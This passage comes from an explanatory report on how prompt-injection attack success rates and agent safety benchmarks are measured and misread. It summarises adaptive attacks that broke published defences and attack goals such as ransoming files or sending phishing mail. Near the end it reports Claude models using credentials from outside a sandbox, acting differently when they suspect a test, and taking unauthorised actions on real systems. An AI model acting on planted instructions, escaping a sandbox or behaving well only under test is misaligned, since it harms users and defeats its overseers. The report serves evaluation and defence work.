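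Most agents are somewhere between these extremes. If the attacker simply repeats the same attacks, differences between cases can only pull the average below the formula's figure, because extra attempts add little in the easy cases. Results for Claude Opus 4.5, a model that Anthropic released in late 2025, follow this pattern. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives its rates on a benchmark of strong attacks from the security company Gray Swan:

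| Attempts | Measured success rate | Rate if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% |

The formula's estimate of the attack success rate is close at ten attempts but far too high at 100, so some cases must be much harder to break than average.

An attacker who studies each failure and revises the attack has a better chance next time. If the chance starts at 1% and rises by one percentage point after every failure, ten attempts give a 43% chance of success, compared with 10% for an attacker who learns nothing. A defender can also learn, by blocking a sender after several suspicious messages. Because the attacker's learning raises the success rate and the defender's lowers it, nobody can reliably work out the rate at 100 attempts from the rate at one, so the tester has to measure both.

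### New attacks on an unchanged agent

A static attack is fixed in advance, while an adaptive attack changes in response to the system under test. In January 2025 NIST's US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), compared the two. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes the test, which used AgentDojo and an agent running on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This model resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor.

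Attackers from the US institute and its British counterpart developed new attacks on a random sample of the office tasks, then tested them on other office tasks. The strongest existing AgentDojo attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one 81%. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, so they did not depend on details of the simulated office.

The agent was the same in both measurements, so the whole difference came from the attackers. The 11% figure measured how well the model resisted attacks written before it existed. Password researchers had the same problem when a cracking tool's default settings made weak passwords look safe.

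CAISI then measured how repeated attempts affected the success rate, using five injection tasks of very different severity. The mildest was to send a harmless email to a stranger. Others were to download and run a malicious program, to send out a login code, and to email a personalised phishing message to everyone the user was meeting that day. The most elaborate was to steal the user's five largest files, delete the originals and demand a ransom. The average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt per task to 80% with 25. If each independent attempt had a 57% chance of success on every task, 25 attempts would almost always have succeeded, so the 80% average implies that at least one task stayed hard.

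The average also doesn't measure what the attacker gains. Running a malicious program had a high success rate and could give the attacker control of the computer. The large data theft had a low success rate, but CAISI argues that a company should still guard against it because it would do so much damage. An agent that always sent harmless emails and never ran malicious code could have the same average as one that did the reverse.

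### Twelve published defences

Developers have usually tested their defences against static attacks too. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues retested twelve defences against attackers who adapted. Some were meant to stop prompt injection, and others to stop jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make a model produce forbidden material. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

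The automated attacks all used a loop in which a program proposed an attack, tried it on the defended model, scored the result and used the score to propose a better one. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, chose the version of the loop that seemed most promising for each defence. It also ran an online contest in which more than 500 people attacked some of the same defences by hand.

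The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. The results for defences against prompt injection include:

| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Marks the trusted text, or repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
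| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Screens text with a separate detector | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate detector | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and looks for the same actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

AgentDojo's static attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the defences in the first row, and 2% against MetaSecAlign. MELON's two figures show how much a result can depend on what the attacker knows. The defence relied on the attacker not knowing about its second run, but an attacker who had read the MELON paper could plan for it.

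On a selected set of scenarios, the search program succeeded in 69%, while the human contestants collectively succeeded in all of them. The comparison favors the humans because a scenario counted as a success if any one of several hundred people broke it, but a popular agent may face that many attackers.

Nasr and colleagues let their attackers use large amounts of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could fail, not how much effort an attack would take. A defence that forces attackers to make thousands of attempts instead of one may still be useful, and the researchers accept that detectors stop unsophisticated attacks. They also warn against ranking the twelve defences by these rates, because they tested each one on the benchmark its inventors had chosen.

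Their main conclusion is that an evaluation can never prove a defence robust, only show that serious attempts to break it failed. Herley described this asymmetry for security in general. It makes the effort behind a low attack success rate as important as the rate itself. A rate of 1% is weak evidence of robustness if the attackers never adapted, but would be impressive after a long and well-funded attack.

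### The Gray Swan competition

Gray Swan ran the largest early test of how often attacks on AI agents succeed, a public contest held from March 8 to April 6, 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports the results. Nearly 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking 22 models in 44 simulated jobs, such as medical clerk and shopping assistant. They could attack directly, by chatting with the agent, or indirectly, by planting instructions in material it would read. Of about 1.8 million attempts, more than 62,000 made an agent break its rules.

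Zou (2025), in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk published that December, gives somewhat different figures for the contest:

| | Paper | Talk |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 22 models in 44 scenarios | 50 agents |
| Developers | 8 named | 10 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | More than 2 million |
| Violations | More than 62,000 | 60,000 |
| Headline rate | 12.7% of sessions | 1 in 25 chats |

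Most of the gaps between the talk and the paper look like rounding and loose wording, and the paper is the better source for exact numbers. Zou's examples of agents are jobs, such as sales and human resources, so the 50 agents are probably the paper's 44 scenarios rounded up, not 50 different models. The paper's totals give one violation for every 29 attempts, or 3.4%. The talk's totals give one in 33, which does not quite match the figure of one in 25 given in the talk.

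The paper's 12.7% is almost four times its rate per attempt because it counts sessions, and a participant could make several attempts in one session. Both sources also mention a success rate of 100%, which counts behaviours. Attackers got every model to produce every type of rule-breaking they targeted at least once. The same month of attacks therefore yields 3.4%, 12.7% or 100%, depending on whether one counts attempts, sessions or behaviours.

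Indirect attacks succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct ones in 5.7%, so the overall rate understates the risk for an agent that reads strangers' documents.

More capable models were slightly harder to attack on average, but the link was weak. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini had similar scores on a difficult science test but very different resistance to attack. GPT-4.5 is much larger than GPT-4o but was not correspondingly more robust. In a later Gray Swan contest, more than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts on 13 models and broke all of them, according to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. The models' failure rates differed sharply and, again, did not consistently follow capability. Other benchmarks gave different results. In the one by Zong and colleagues, the models that did best at their tasks tended to resist attacks worst.

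Contests can also distort attack success rates. OpenAI's o3 joined the first contest late, when participants had already had weeks to refine their attacks, which may have inflated its rate. In the second contest, attacks that broke the most robust models often worked on weaker ones, but attacks that broke weaker models rarely worked on the most robust ones. A weak model can therefore become less secure when someone develops attacks against a stronger one.

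Gray Swan turned the best attacks from the first contest into a benchmark of 4,700 attacks and ran them against 19 models. A single attempt at each behaviour produced violations for 20% to 60% of behaviours, depending on the model. For most models, 10 to 100 attempts were enough to produce violations for almost all behaviours. These rates are far higher than those in the contest, mainly because the benchmark contains only attacks that had already worked against at least one model.

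### When two rates are comparable

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set out conditions for comparing attack success rates. They use the analogy of a medical trial in which 65% of patients survive for two years on a new drug and 40% survive for three years on the old one. These results don't show that the new drug is better, however many patients took part, because the two percentages estimate survival over different periods.

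According to the paper, testers should define three things before measuring attacks: what counts as success, which goals the attacker might pursue, and the conditions of the attack, including the attacker's knowledge and resources. They should also state how they combine individual attempts into a rate. Two rates are comparable if these definitions and the counting method match, and if each test measures what its definition describes. The paper's examples come from jailbreaking, but the reasoning applies equally to prompt injection.

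One study reported that a jailbreak method called Generation Exploitation succeeded on 89% of harmful requests and another, GCG, on 31%, both against the same Llama 2 model. Generation Exploitation varies the settings that control how randomly a model picks its words. For each request, the study took eight responses at each of 49 settings and judged the most promising of the 392. For GCG, it judged a single response. If each response has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 responses is 98%, so the extra responses alone could have produced much of the gap.

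Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how far repetition alone could raise the success rate. They gave a small Llama 2 model 160 unaltered requests from another study and took 50 responses to each, with the randomness turned up. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. The other study had reported 31% for the same requests with one response each, and 88% for the best of 17 specialised jailbreaks, which also had about 50 tries. The two studies used different judges, so 83% and 88% are only roughly comparable. Even so, most of the jailbreak's apparent advantage could have come from trying many times.

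A poor choice of requests can also make an attack success rate misleading. Some of the 160 supposedly harmful requests were innocent, including one for advice on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering one of the ten requests about politics would clearly break OpenAI's rules, while seven were borderline and two were plainly acceptable. If a model answered all ten, the attack success rate in this category would be 100%, even though the model might have done little wrong.

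Finally, the judge makes mistakes. Suppose the true success rate is α, the judge recognises a share *t* of real successes, and it wrongly counts a share *f* of failures as successes. The rate it reports is, on average:

*t* × α + *f* × (1 − α)

Two models with the same true attack success rate can get different scores from the same judge. Suppose the true rate is 50% for both. For the first model, the judge recognises 76% of successful attacks and miscounts 16% of failed ones as successes, so it reports 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 46%. The second model's writing style makes the judge more likely to count an attack as successful, so the judge recognises 90% of successes, miscounts 30% of failures and reports 60%. The judge is right 80% of the time about each model, yet the second appears considerably less safe. Collecting more data would not help, because the error is systematic. AgentDojo avoids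 most of this problem by checking what the agent did, such as whether it transferred money, but a tester who wants to know whether a text is dangerous still needs a judge.

Attacking models is still useful for finding flaws, because one successful attack shows that a flaw exists, whatever the success rate.

### Rates in developers' own reports

Developers publish attack success rates in system cards, the documents that describe how they tested a new model. Anthropic's cards give the most detail, and its rates fell sharply during 2026. The following figures come from reports on those cards by VentureBeat for Opus 4.6, released in February, VentureBeat again for the browser tests of Opus 4.8, released in May, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* for the rest:

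| Model | Test | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | Browser, no safeguards | Rate per attempt | 31.5% |
| Opus 4.8 | Browser, with safeguards | Rate per attempt | 0.5% |
| Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 5.5% |
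| Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 2.0% |

The attack success rate for browser agents running on Opus 5 was zero across 129 scenarios. Anthropic has since published a card for Mythos 5.2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of that card, notes that it also has a section on prompt injection.

The tests changed along with the models, so the rates in the table are not directly comparable. Opus 4.6 worked through a graphical interface and Opus 4.8 through a browser, which gives the attacker different openings. The number of attempts also changed, from 200 to 15. Safeguards, meaning extra protections around the model, cut one model's rate from 31.5% to 0.5%. The Decoder says the Opus 5 result applies to Anthropic's own software, which suggests that safeguards were active. If so, Opus 5's rate of zero should be compared with the 0.5%, not the 31.5%, and the improvement is small.

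Results for coding agents show the risk of reading such figures as a trend. Opus 4.6 had an attack success rate of zero over 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. Digital Applied (2026) reports rates of 2.09% for the later Opus 4.8 and 0.41% for Fable 5, under adaptive attack with 200 attempts per scenario. The higher rate for Opus 4.8 probably reflects a harder test rather than a weaker model. Anthropic says it assessed Sonnet 5, another 2026 model, partly with a new benchmark.

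Old benchmarks can also become too easy. According to the notes in *Prompt Injection Robustness*, attacks in the benchmark from Gray Swan's first contest succeeded against Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, only 0.1% of the time with one attempt and hardly more often with 100. In the browser test without safeguards, the same model had an attack success rate of 5.9%. Gray Swan now repeats its contest on indirect attacks. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, lists rounds of this contest in late 2025 and early 2026, then in April, June, July and August, so attackers have had many chances to find new methods.

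The cards also use more than one unit of counting. Suppose a tester attacks each of 129 scenarios ten times and succeeds twice in each of 20 scenarios and never in the rest. The rate per attempt is 40 of 1,290, or 3%. The rate per scenario, which counts a scenario as broken if any attempt works, is 20 of 129, or 16%. Anthropic reports both rates, and either may appear in a headline.

OpenAI's April 2026 card for GPT-5.5 gives a robustness score (higher is better) against attacks OpenAI already knew. The score covers only connectors, which link the model to outside services. Subtracting it from 100% would not give a figure comparable with Anthropic's, because the threat is different.

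An agent with no failures in the 129 browser scenarios could still have a failure rate of up to 2.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level, even if the scenarios were a random sample of everything it might encounter. They are not a random sample of future attacks, because people will write those attacks after studying the model.

### Progress on a fixed test

Someone who accepts all these objections could still reply that a rough attack success rate shows progress if the test stays the same. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too heavy can still show whether a diet is working.

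The arithmetic supports this reply. If the judge makes mistakes at the same rates for two models, the difference between their reported rates is (*t* − *f*) times the true difference. With the first judge from the earlier example, a true fall from 50% to 30% would be reported as a fall from 46% to 34%, which is smaller but in the same direction. On this reasoning, the fall from 5.5% to 2.0% on the Gray Swan benchmark is good evidence that Opus 5 resists those attacks better than Opus 4.8, because both models faced the same benchmark with the same number of attempts.

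In *How We Evaluate Model Risk*, Hofer, Fischer and Baader of the security company Snyk give every model the same tools, data and instructions, so that only the model differs. They combine the resulting attack success rates into a risk score from 0 to 1,000. In August 2026, successive OpenAI models scored 221 (GPT-5), 136 (GPT-5.2), 92 (GPT-5.5) and 83 (GPT-5.6 Terra). No single developer's card could have shown this steady improvement as clearly, although Snyk designed the score itself.

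Attack success rates depend heavily on what the tester holds fixed. If the attacks are fixed, developers can train their models to resist them, and the rate will fall even if the models are no better at resisting other attacks. The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet had improved on a fixed set of attacks, but new attacks then succeeded against it 81% of the time. It may still have resisted the new attacks better than its predecessor, but testers would have had to try them on both models to find out.

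Snyk instead fixes the attacker's method and budget. An AI model writes an injection, sees how the agent responds, and revises the injection, starting afresh with each agent. Because the model writes the attacks during the test, developers cannot prepare for the specific attacks in advance. Hofer and colleagues acknowledge that their numbers still depend on this particular attacker, and that a stronger one or a larger budget could raise them. They also expect attack success rates to approach zero as models improve, until the test no longer separates good models from one another. When that happens, they plan to strengthen the attacker and add harder tasks. The new scores will not be comparable with the old ones unless they also run the older models through the new test.

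The reply is therefore right about the direction of the change but much weaker on how often attacks succeed. A company can reasonably use the fall from 5.5% to 2.0% to choose between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. To decide whether to let an agent read strangers' emails and make payments, though, it needs to know how often the attackers it will face would succeed. The 2.0% figure is for 15 attempts with attacks that Gray Swan had already collected.

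## Whether agent safety benchmarks agree with one another

An agent safety benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for deciding whether an agent behaved safely. Some benchmarks use prompt injection, while others test whether an agent will help a criminal or break rules to meet a target. A company choosing between two models may find that different benchmarks rank them in opposite orders. It then faces the same problem as a customer who sees two rating firms grade a supplier differently.

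### What forty benchmarks test

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 40 benchmarks published between April 2023 and March 2026. Of these, 34 run in sandboxes, which are isolated environments where the agent's actions have no outside effects. Four run real tools in sealed-off software containers, one uses live websites, and one has an AI model imitate the tools.

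Li and colleagues argue that more realistic tests find more unsafe behaviour. In ToolEmu, which uses simulated tools, the safest agent failed 23.9% of the time. In OpenAgentSafety, which uses real tools in containers, agents behaved unsafely in 50% to 86% of the tasks that gave them an opportunity to do so. But the two benchmarks used different tasks and models, so realism may not explain the gap.

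Twenty-four of the 40 benchmarks report safety without measuring usefulness, so an agent can score well on them by refusing everything. Only two weight failures by severity, so the others could count an unnecessary notification and a $10,000 transfer to the wrong account as equally bad.

No benchmark in the survey mainly tests robustness, though seven cover it partially. Robustness includes behaving consistently when someone rewords a request and not letting one early mistake ruin a long task. One author decided which risks each benchmark covers, with AI models flagging possible errors, so another reader might classify some benchmarks differently. The survey also found that nobody had validated benchmark results against records of real incidents.

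### Twelve models on four tests

Li and colleagues then compared twelve models on four benchmarks. They ran the first three themselves and used published results for the fourth:

- **AgentHarm** tests whether an agent carries out harmful requests from its user, such as committing fraud (50 tasks).
- **AgentDojo** tests prompt injection (250 cases).
- **InjecAgent** also tests prompt injection (50 cases, using a strengthened attack because most models had resisted the basic one almost perfectly).
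- **ODCV-Bench** has no attacker. It tests whether an agent breaks legal or ethical rules when under pressure to meet a target (40 scenarios, each in two versions).

The table gives the published share of unsafe results for five of the models. Llama 4 Maverick has no AgentHarm score because of technical limits on access to the model.

| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
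| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 100% | 0% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 100% | 0% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 100% | 0% | 45% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 2% | 67% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | – | 92% | 42% | 16% |

Llama 4 Maverick had by far the worst result on InjecAgent but the second-best on ODCV-Bench. Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the safest models on AgentHarm but the second-worst on ODCV-Bench.

### Measuring agreement with Kendall's W

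Kendall's W measures how closely several rankings of the same items agree, from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). The study calculated it for the 11 models with scores on all four benchmarks.

The first step is to rank the models on each benchmark from 1 (safest) to 11 and add up each model's four ranks. If all four rankings were identical, the totals would be 4, 8, 12 and so on up to 44. If they conflicted, good and bad ranks would offset each other and the totals would cluster around the average, 24. The next step is to subtract 24 from each total, square the differences and add them up. If *D* is that sum, *m* the number of rankings and *n* the number of models, then:

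W = 12 × *D* ÷ (*m*² × (*n*³ − *n*))

With four rankings of 11 models, this simplifies to *D* ÷ 1,760, and 1,760 is the value of *D* under perfect agreement.

The study found a W of 0.10. Random rankings have an average W of 1 ÷ *m*, or 0.25 for four rankings. This average is above zero because some models will happen to do well or badly several times. The benchmarks therefore agreed slightly less than random rankings would on average. The p-value of 0.94 means that random rankings would produce a W at least this high 94% of the time.

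This result shows no sign of agreement, but it is weak evidence that the benchmarks are unrelated. On InjecAgent, ten of the 11 models tied at zero, so the ranking only separates Grok 4.20 from the rest. The ten may not be equally safe, since zero successes in 50 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to 7%. Small samples also make the AgentHarm ranking less certain. GPT-5.4 had two unsafe results in 50 and GLM-5.1 had six, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Such noise would make rankings disagree even if the benchmarks measured the same thing.

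### A possible error in the AgentDojo scores

In the study, the benchmarks disagreed most strikingly on GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which did well on AgentHarm but failed every AgentDojo case. The AgentDojo score for GPT-5.4 is hard to reconcile with another result. *AutoRedClaw* (2026), a study of attacks on agents that keep instructions and memory in files, reports that attacks from AgentDojo succeeded against GPT-5.4 at most 1% of the time. The two studies may have used different attacks and agent software, but those differences would have to explain why the model failed 100% of the time in one study and at most 1% in the other.

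The AgentDojo column may be reversed. Li and colleagues calculated attack success by subtracting AgentDojo's "security" figure from 1. If that figure was already the share of attacks that succeeded, their result is the share that failed, and a score of 100% means the model resisted every attack.

Another explanation in the study is that the three models with scores of 100% are so capable that they follow all instructions, including planted ones. The study points out that the models ranked similarly in four of AgentDojo's five settings. But the rankings would be just as similar if all the scores were reversed, so their similarity cannot show which explanation is right.

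The error would greatly change the measured agreement. Recalculating W from the published scores, with the standard correction for ties, gives about 0.19 rather than the reported 0.10, perhaps because the study handled ties differently. Reversing the AgentDojo scores raises W to about 0.56, well above the average of 0.25 expected by chance. Part of the increase comes from Grok 4.20, which would then be the least safe of the 11 models on every benchmark. The finding of no agreement is uncertain until someone checks the original AgentDojo results. The contrasting results for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick do not depend on AgentDojo.

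### When disagreement is the right answer

Even if the W of 0.10 is correct, it does not show that any of the four benchmarks is bad. They may rank models differently because they test different abilities. A model may refuse to help a fraudster but follow instructions hidden in an email, or the other way around.

Disagreement is more worrying when two benchmarks target the same risk, as AgentDojo and InjecAgent do. In the published figures, every injection succeeded against three models on one benchmark, and none succeeded against the same three models on the other. If those figures are right, at least one of the benchmarks is a poor measure of vulnerability to prompt injection in general. But the AgentDojo column may be reversed, in which case the two benchmarks agree about these models.

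Results can also vary widely within one benchmark. *Risky-Bench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents that order food, book travel and help customers in shops. In one example, a false product description leads an agent to order food that is unsafe for a user with an allergy. Across all tasks, attacks succeeded between 25% and 60% of the time, depending on the agent. But attacks on Qwen-Plus in travel tasks succeeded 14% of the time when they came through the user's requests and more than 80% of the time when the attacker forged the results of the agent's tools. Forging tool results requires more access than typing a request, so a company needs to know what access its attackers are likely to have.

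Disagreement between benchmarks matters most to anyone who wants a single overall safety score, because the ranking can depend on how much weight each benchmark gets. If InjecAgent and ODCV-Bench count equally, Gemini 3.1 Pro averages 22.5% and Llama 4 Maverick 29%, so Gemini looks safer. If ODCV-Bench counts twice, Gemini gets 30% and Llama about 25%, and the order reverses. A company whose agent reads strangers' emails should look at InjecAgent, and one that gives its agent sales targets should look at ODCV-Bench.

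### Safetywashing

Safety benchmarks can also rank models in much the same order only because they all measure general capability. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues found that scores on many AI safety benchmarks rose with general capability. A developer could therefore make a model more capable and present its higher scores as progress on safety, hence the paper's title.

Later work on agents found less consistent links with capability. Li and colleagues describe two benchmarks, AgentMisalignment, in which more capable agents misbehaved more on average, and BAD-ACTS, in which larger models were often easier to manipulate. The link was weak in Gray Swan's contests. A high score on an agent benchmark therefore isn't always a sign of capability. A weak model can even look safe because it fails to carry out the attacker's instructions. WASP, a test of web agents, calls this "security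 by incompetence".

A developer could exploit this by making an agent less useful and reporting that it had become safer. Li and colleagues recommend comparing the safety of agents that are equally good at ordinary tasks and publishing how closely each safety score correlates with general capability.

### Harnesses and judges

The same model can get different scores in different harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions). *AutoRedClaw* provides a benchmark of attacks on an agent's stored instructions, memory and skills. These attacks succeeded 65% of the time against Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A company that relied on the near-zero AgentDojo results for GPT-5.4 might not expect an OpenAI agent to be so vulnerable. However, the researchers found the new attacks by searching for weaknesses themselves, so the 65% does not show how often ordinary attackers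 would succeed.

*REDAgentBench* (2026) tests six models in three harnesses on 1,661 cases. It identifies a "recognition-execution gap", in which an agent says it recognises a rule or risk but takes the harmful action anyway. For example, an agent might write that company policy forbids deleting customer records and then delete them. A judge who credited the statement would overrate the agent's safety.

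The benchmark's measured success rates also changed when judges inspected the state of the system as well as the agent's record of its actions. Judges who see only the record may overestimate an attack's success if the agent reports sending a file when the transfer failed, or underestimate it if the agent leaves out a harmful change.

The simulated tools can also be faulty. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) checked whether tools in published benchmarks did what they reported doing, and confirmed defects in four benchmarks. If a simulated bank's payment tool reports success but never changes the balance, a judge who reads the tool's report will conclude that the attacker got the money, while one who checks the account will conclude that the attacker did not.

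Checking the system's final state is not enough either. Liu, Yang and colleagues point out in *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* that an agent can give a correct, harmless answer after opening files it had no permission to read. Reading the files doesn't change them, so the final state shows nothing wrong. A judge needs both the final state and an independent log of what the agent did.

### Models that suspect a test

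A benchmark result is useful only if the agent behaves similarly outside the test. This is harder to assume with recent models, which often detect signs that they are being tested.

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), it is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, which is available to everyone but has stronger safeguards against misuse. One of Anthropic's tests placed models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and recorded whether they used credentials or files from outside it. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports the results:

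| Model | Scenarios in which it used outside credentials or files |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

Suspicions of being tested also appeared more often in Mythos 5.2's output than in that of other recent Claude models. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict.

A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a model suspects a test in a share *a* of scenarios. If it misbehaves at rate *x* when it suspects a test and at rate *y* when it does not, the measured rate is:

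*a* × *x* + (1 − *a*) × *y*

A measured misbehavior rate of 3.1% does not by itself show how often a model misbehaves when it doesn't suspect a test. If suspicion makes no difference, that rate is also 3.1%. But if the model suspects a test in 90% of scenarios and never misbehaves in those, it misbehaves in 31% of the rest (3.1% ÷ 0.1).

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites an analysis published by Anthropic, in which an investigator reviewed conversations from a separate set of behavioural tests using tools for reading a model's internal states. An AI judge then rated whether the model's awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice. The judge found that it had in 43% of conversations for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the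 model's behaviour, or in which direction.

Those figures suggest that awareness does not explain all of the improvement in the sandbox test. If Mythos 5.2 had suspected a test in 43% of the sandbox scenarios, behaved perfectly in those, and behaved like Mythos 5 in the rest, its rate would have been 0.57 × 39%, or about 22%, rather than the measured 3.1%. Opus 5.5 also scored about as well as Mythos 5.2 with less measured awareness. Awareness could still explain the whole improvement if it was much more common in the sandbox test than in the behavioural tests, or if the analysis missed much of it.

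A model that suspects it is being tested can also behave worse, if it decides that its actions have no real consequences. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access.

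Anthropic later recreated the incidents in a simulation. Two other Claude models took harmful actions less often than Mythos 5, and only after stating that the environment was simulated. The simulation may therefore overstate how often they would take such actions if they believed the systems were real. Anthropic said it was "cautious about how far these results generalize to the real world".

Mythos 5 also caused problems in testing by the UK's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given it internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. Mythos 5 also did unusually badly in Anthropic's own tests for recklessness, biased reasoning and willingness to probe boundaries. These scores agree with the real events, which is some evidence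 that the tests measure something relevant. But Anthropic selected those tests because they matched behaviour it had already seen in the incidents. A stronger check would be whether scores recorded before release predict which models later cause harm.

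## Attack-based and attribute-based measures compared

Nine kinds of security score, six for ordinary computer systems and three for AI agents, compare as follows:

| Score | Kind | Who scores, and who pays | Checked against | What the check found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS: severity of a software flaw | Attribute | NIST, with public money, or whoever submits the flaw, often the software's maker | Records of exploited flaws | Fixing flaws that score 7 or more catches about 1.5 times as many exploited flaws as a random choice |
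| EPSS: chance that attackers will use a flaw | Outcome | Empirical Security, which publishes the scores and sells support | Exploitation in the next 30 days | It catches about 12 times as many exploited flaws as a random choice |
| PCI DSS: a company that takes card payments | Mainly attribute | An auditor or scanning firm that the company chooses and pays, or the company itself | A test shop with planted flaws | All six scanning services certified the shop while it had serious flaws |
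| Compliance score of a US defence contractor | Attribute | The contractor, at its own expense | Outside assessments | One contractor reported 104 points, and its consultant found −142 |
| Security rating: a company's defences seen from the internet | Attribute | A rating firm, paid by its customers | Breaches and insurance claims | Ratings predicted claims, and similar features predicted breaches |
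| Password entropy: a set of password rules | Attribute | The website that sets the rules, at its own expense | Leaked passwords | With an eight-character minimum, an attack guessed 62 times as many passwords as the formula predicted |
| AIVSS: a flaw in an AI agent | Attribute | Any assessor, including the company that runs the agent | A survey of the scheme's contributors | Their ranking of risks differed from the scores |
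| Attack success rate: an AI agent or a defence | Attack | The developer, or outside researchers and contest organisers | Attacks adapted to the target | One model's rate rose from 11% to 81% |
| Agent safety benchmark: an agent's behaviour | Mostly attack | Researchers and developers | Other benchmarks | Four benchmarks showed no agreement, though one set of results may be reversed |

### Recurring faults

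Most of these scores came into use before anyone had compared them with real attacks. EPSS is the clearest exception, because its makers fit it to records of exploitation. Rating firms have also compared their grades with insurance claims. Researchers did not check CVSS against attacks until ten years after its first version.

People often read a CVSS score as a measure of risk, but it measures only severity. AIVSS scores are easy to misread in the same way because they start from a CVSS score. EPSS avoids this problem by estimating only the likelihood of exploitation. Attack success rates usually ignore severity, counting a harmless email and a ransom demand as one success each.

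Whoever does the scoring often has a stake in the result. Defence contractors grade themselves, merchants pay the firms that scan them, and AI developers publish attack success rates for their own models. The password formula avoids this problem because anyone who applies it to the same rules gets the same number. Benchmarks also avoid it when independent researchers run them.

A PCI DSS audit describes a company on one date, but customers rely on the certificate for a year. EPSS avoids this problem by publishing new scores every day, and rating firms can scan a company as often as they like.

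A single number can also hide very different weaknesses. A defence contractor can score the same 95 points with trillions of different sets of gaps. EPSS and password guess numbers mostly avoid this problem because each measures one kind of event, whether a flaw is exploited or a password is guessed. EPSS has only one of the faults discussed here, an interested scorer, because its developer also supplies most of the evidence for it.

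### Mixed results for test attacks

Attack-based measures did better for passwords, where cracking programs exposed large errors in the entropy formula. Attribute-based measures did better when researchers fitted them to outcomes, as in EPSS and the forecasts of company breaches. For AI agents, tests with weak attacks misled developers, whose defences looked almost perfect until attackers adapted to them. Test attacks on safes, smart-card chips and hospital staff help explain these mixed results.

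### Safes

Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a US testing organisation, rates safes by how long they resist expert attack. *Burglary Rating Classification*, a guide from Security Safe Store, describes the rules. A TL-15 safe must withstand 15 minutes of attack, not counting pauses, with hand tools, picks, portable electric tools, carbide drills and pressure devices. For a TL-30 safe, the testers have 30 minutes and can also use power saws and abrasive cutting wheels. A safe fails either test if the testers open the door or cut a six-square-inch hole through the door or front.

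The rating also specifies where testers attack. Under ULSE's *Standard for Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2005), they attack only the door and front of a TL-30 safe, but also the body of a TL-30X6 safe. UL Solutions' *Anti-theft Device Testing and Certification* describes a separate standard for gun safes, in which the tests for the top two levels both last ten minutes. At the higher level, testers have more advanced tools, and the largest hole allowed is two square inches instead of six. A time in minutes therefore means little without the other test conditions.

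*Safecracking for the computer scientist* (Blaze, 2004) explains why even these careful ratings are not strict limits. A burglar with a tool invented after the test might get in sooner, but more often would take much longer than testers with the best equipment in a laboratory. The US government rates some of its containers at zero minutes against forced entry, yet opening one in the field can take an hour or more.

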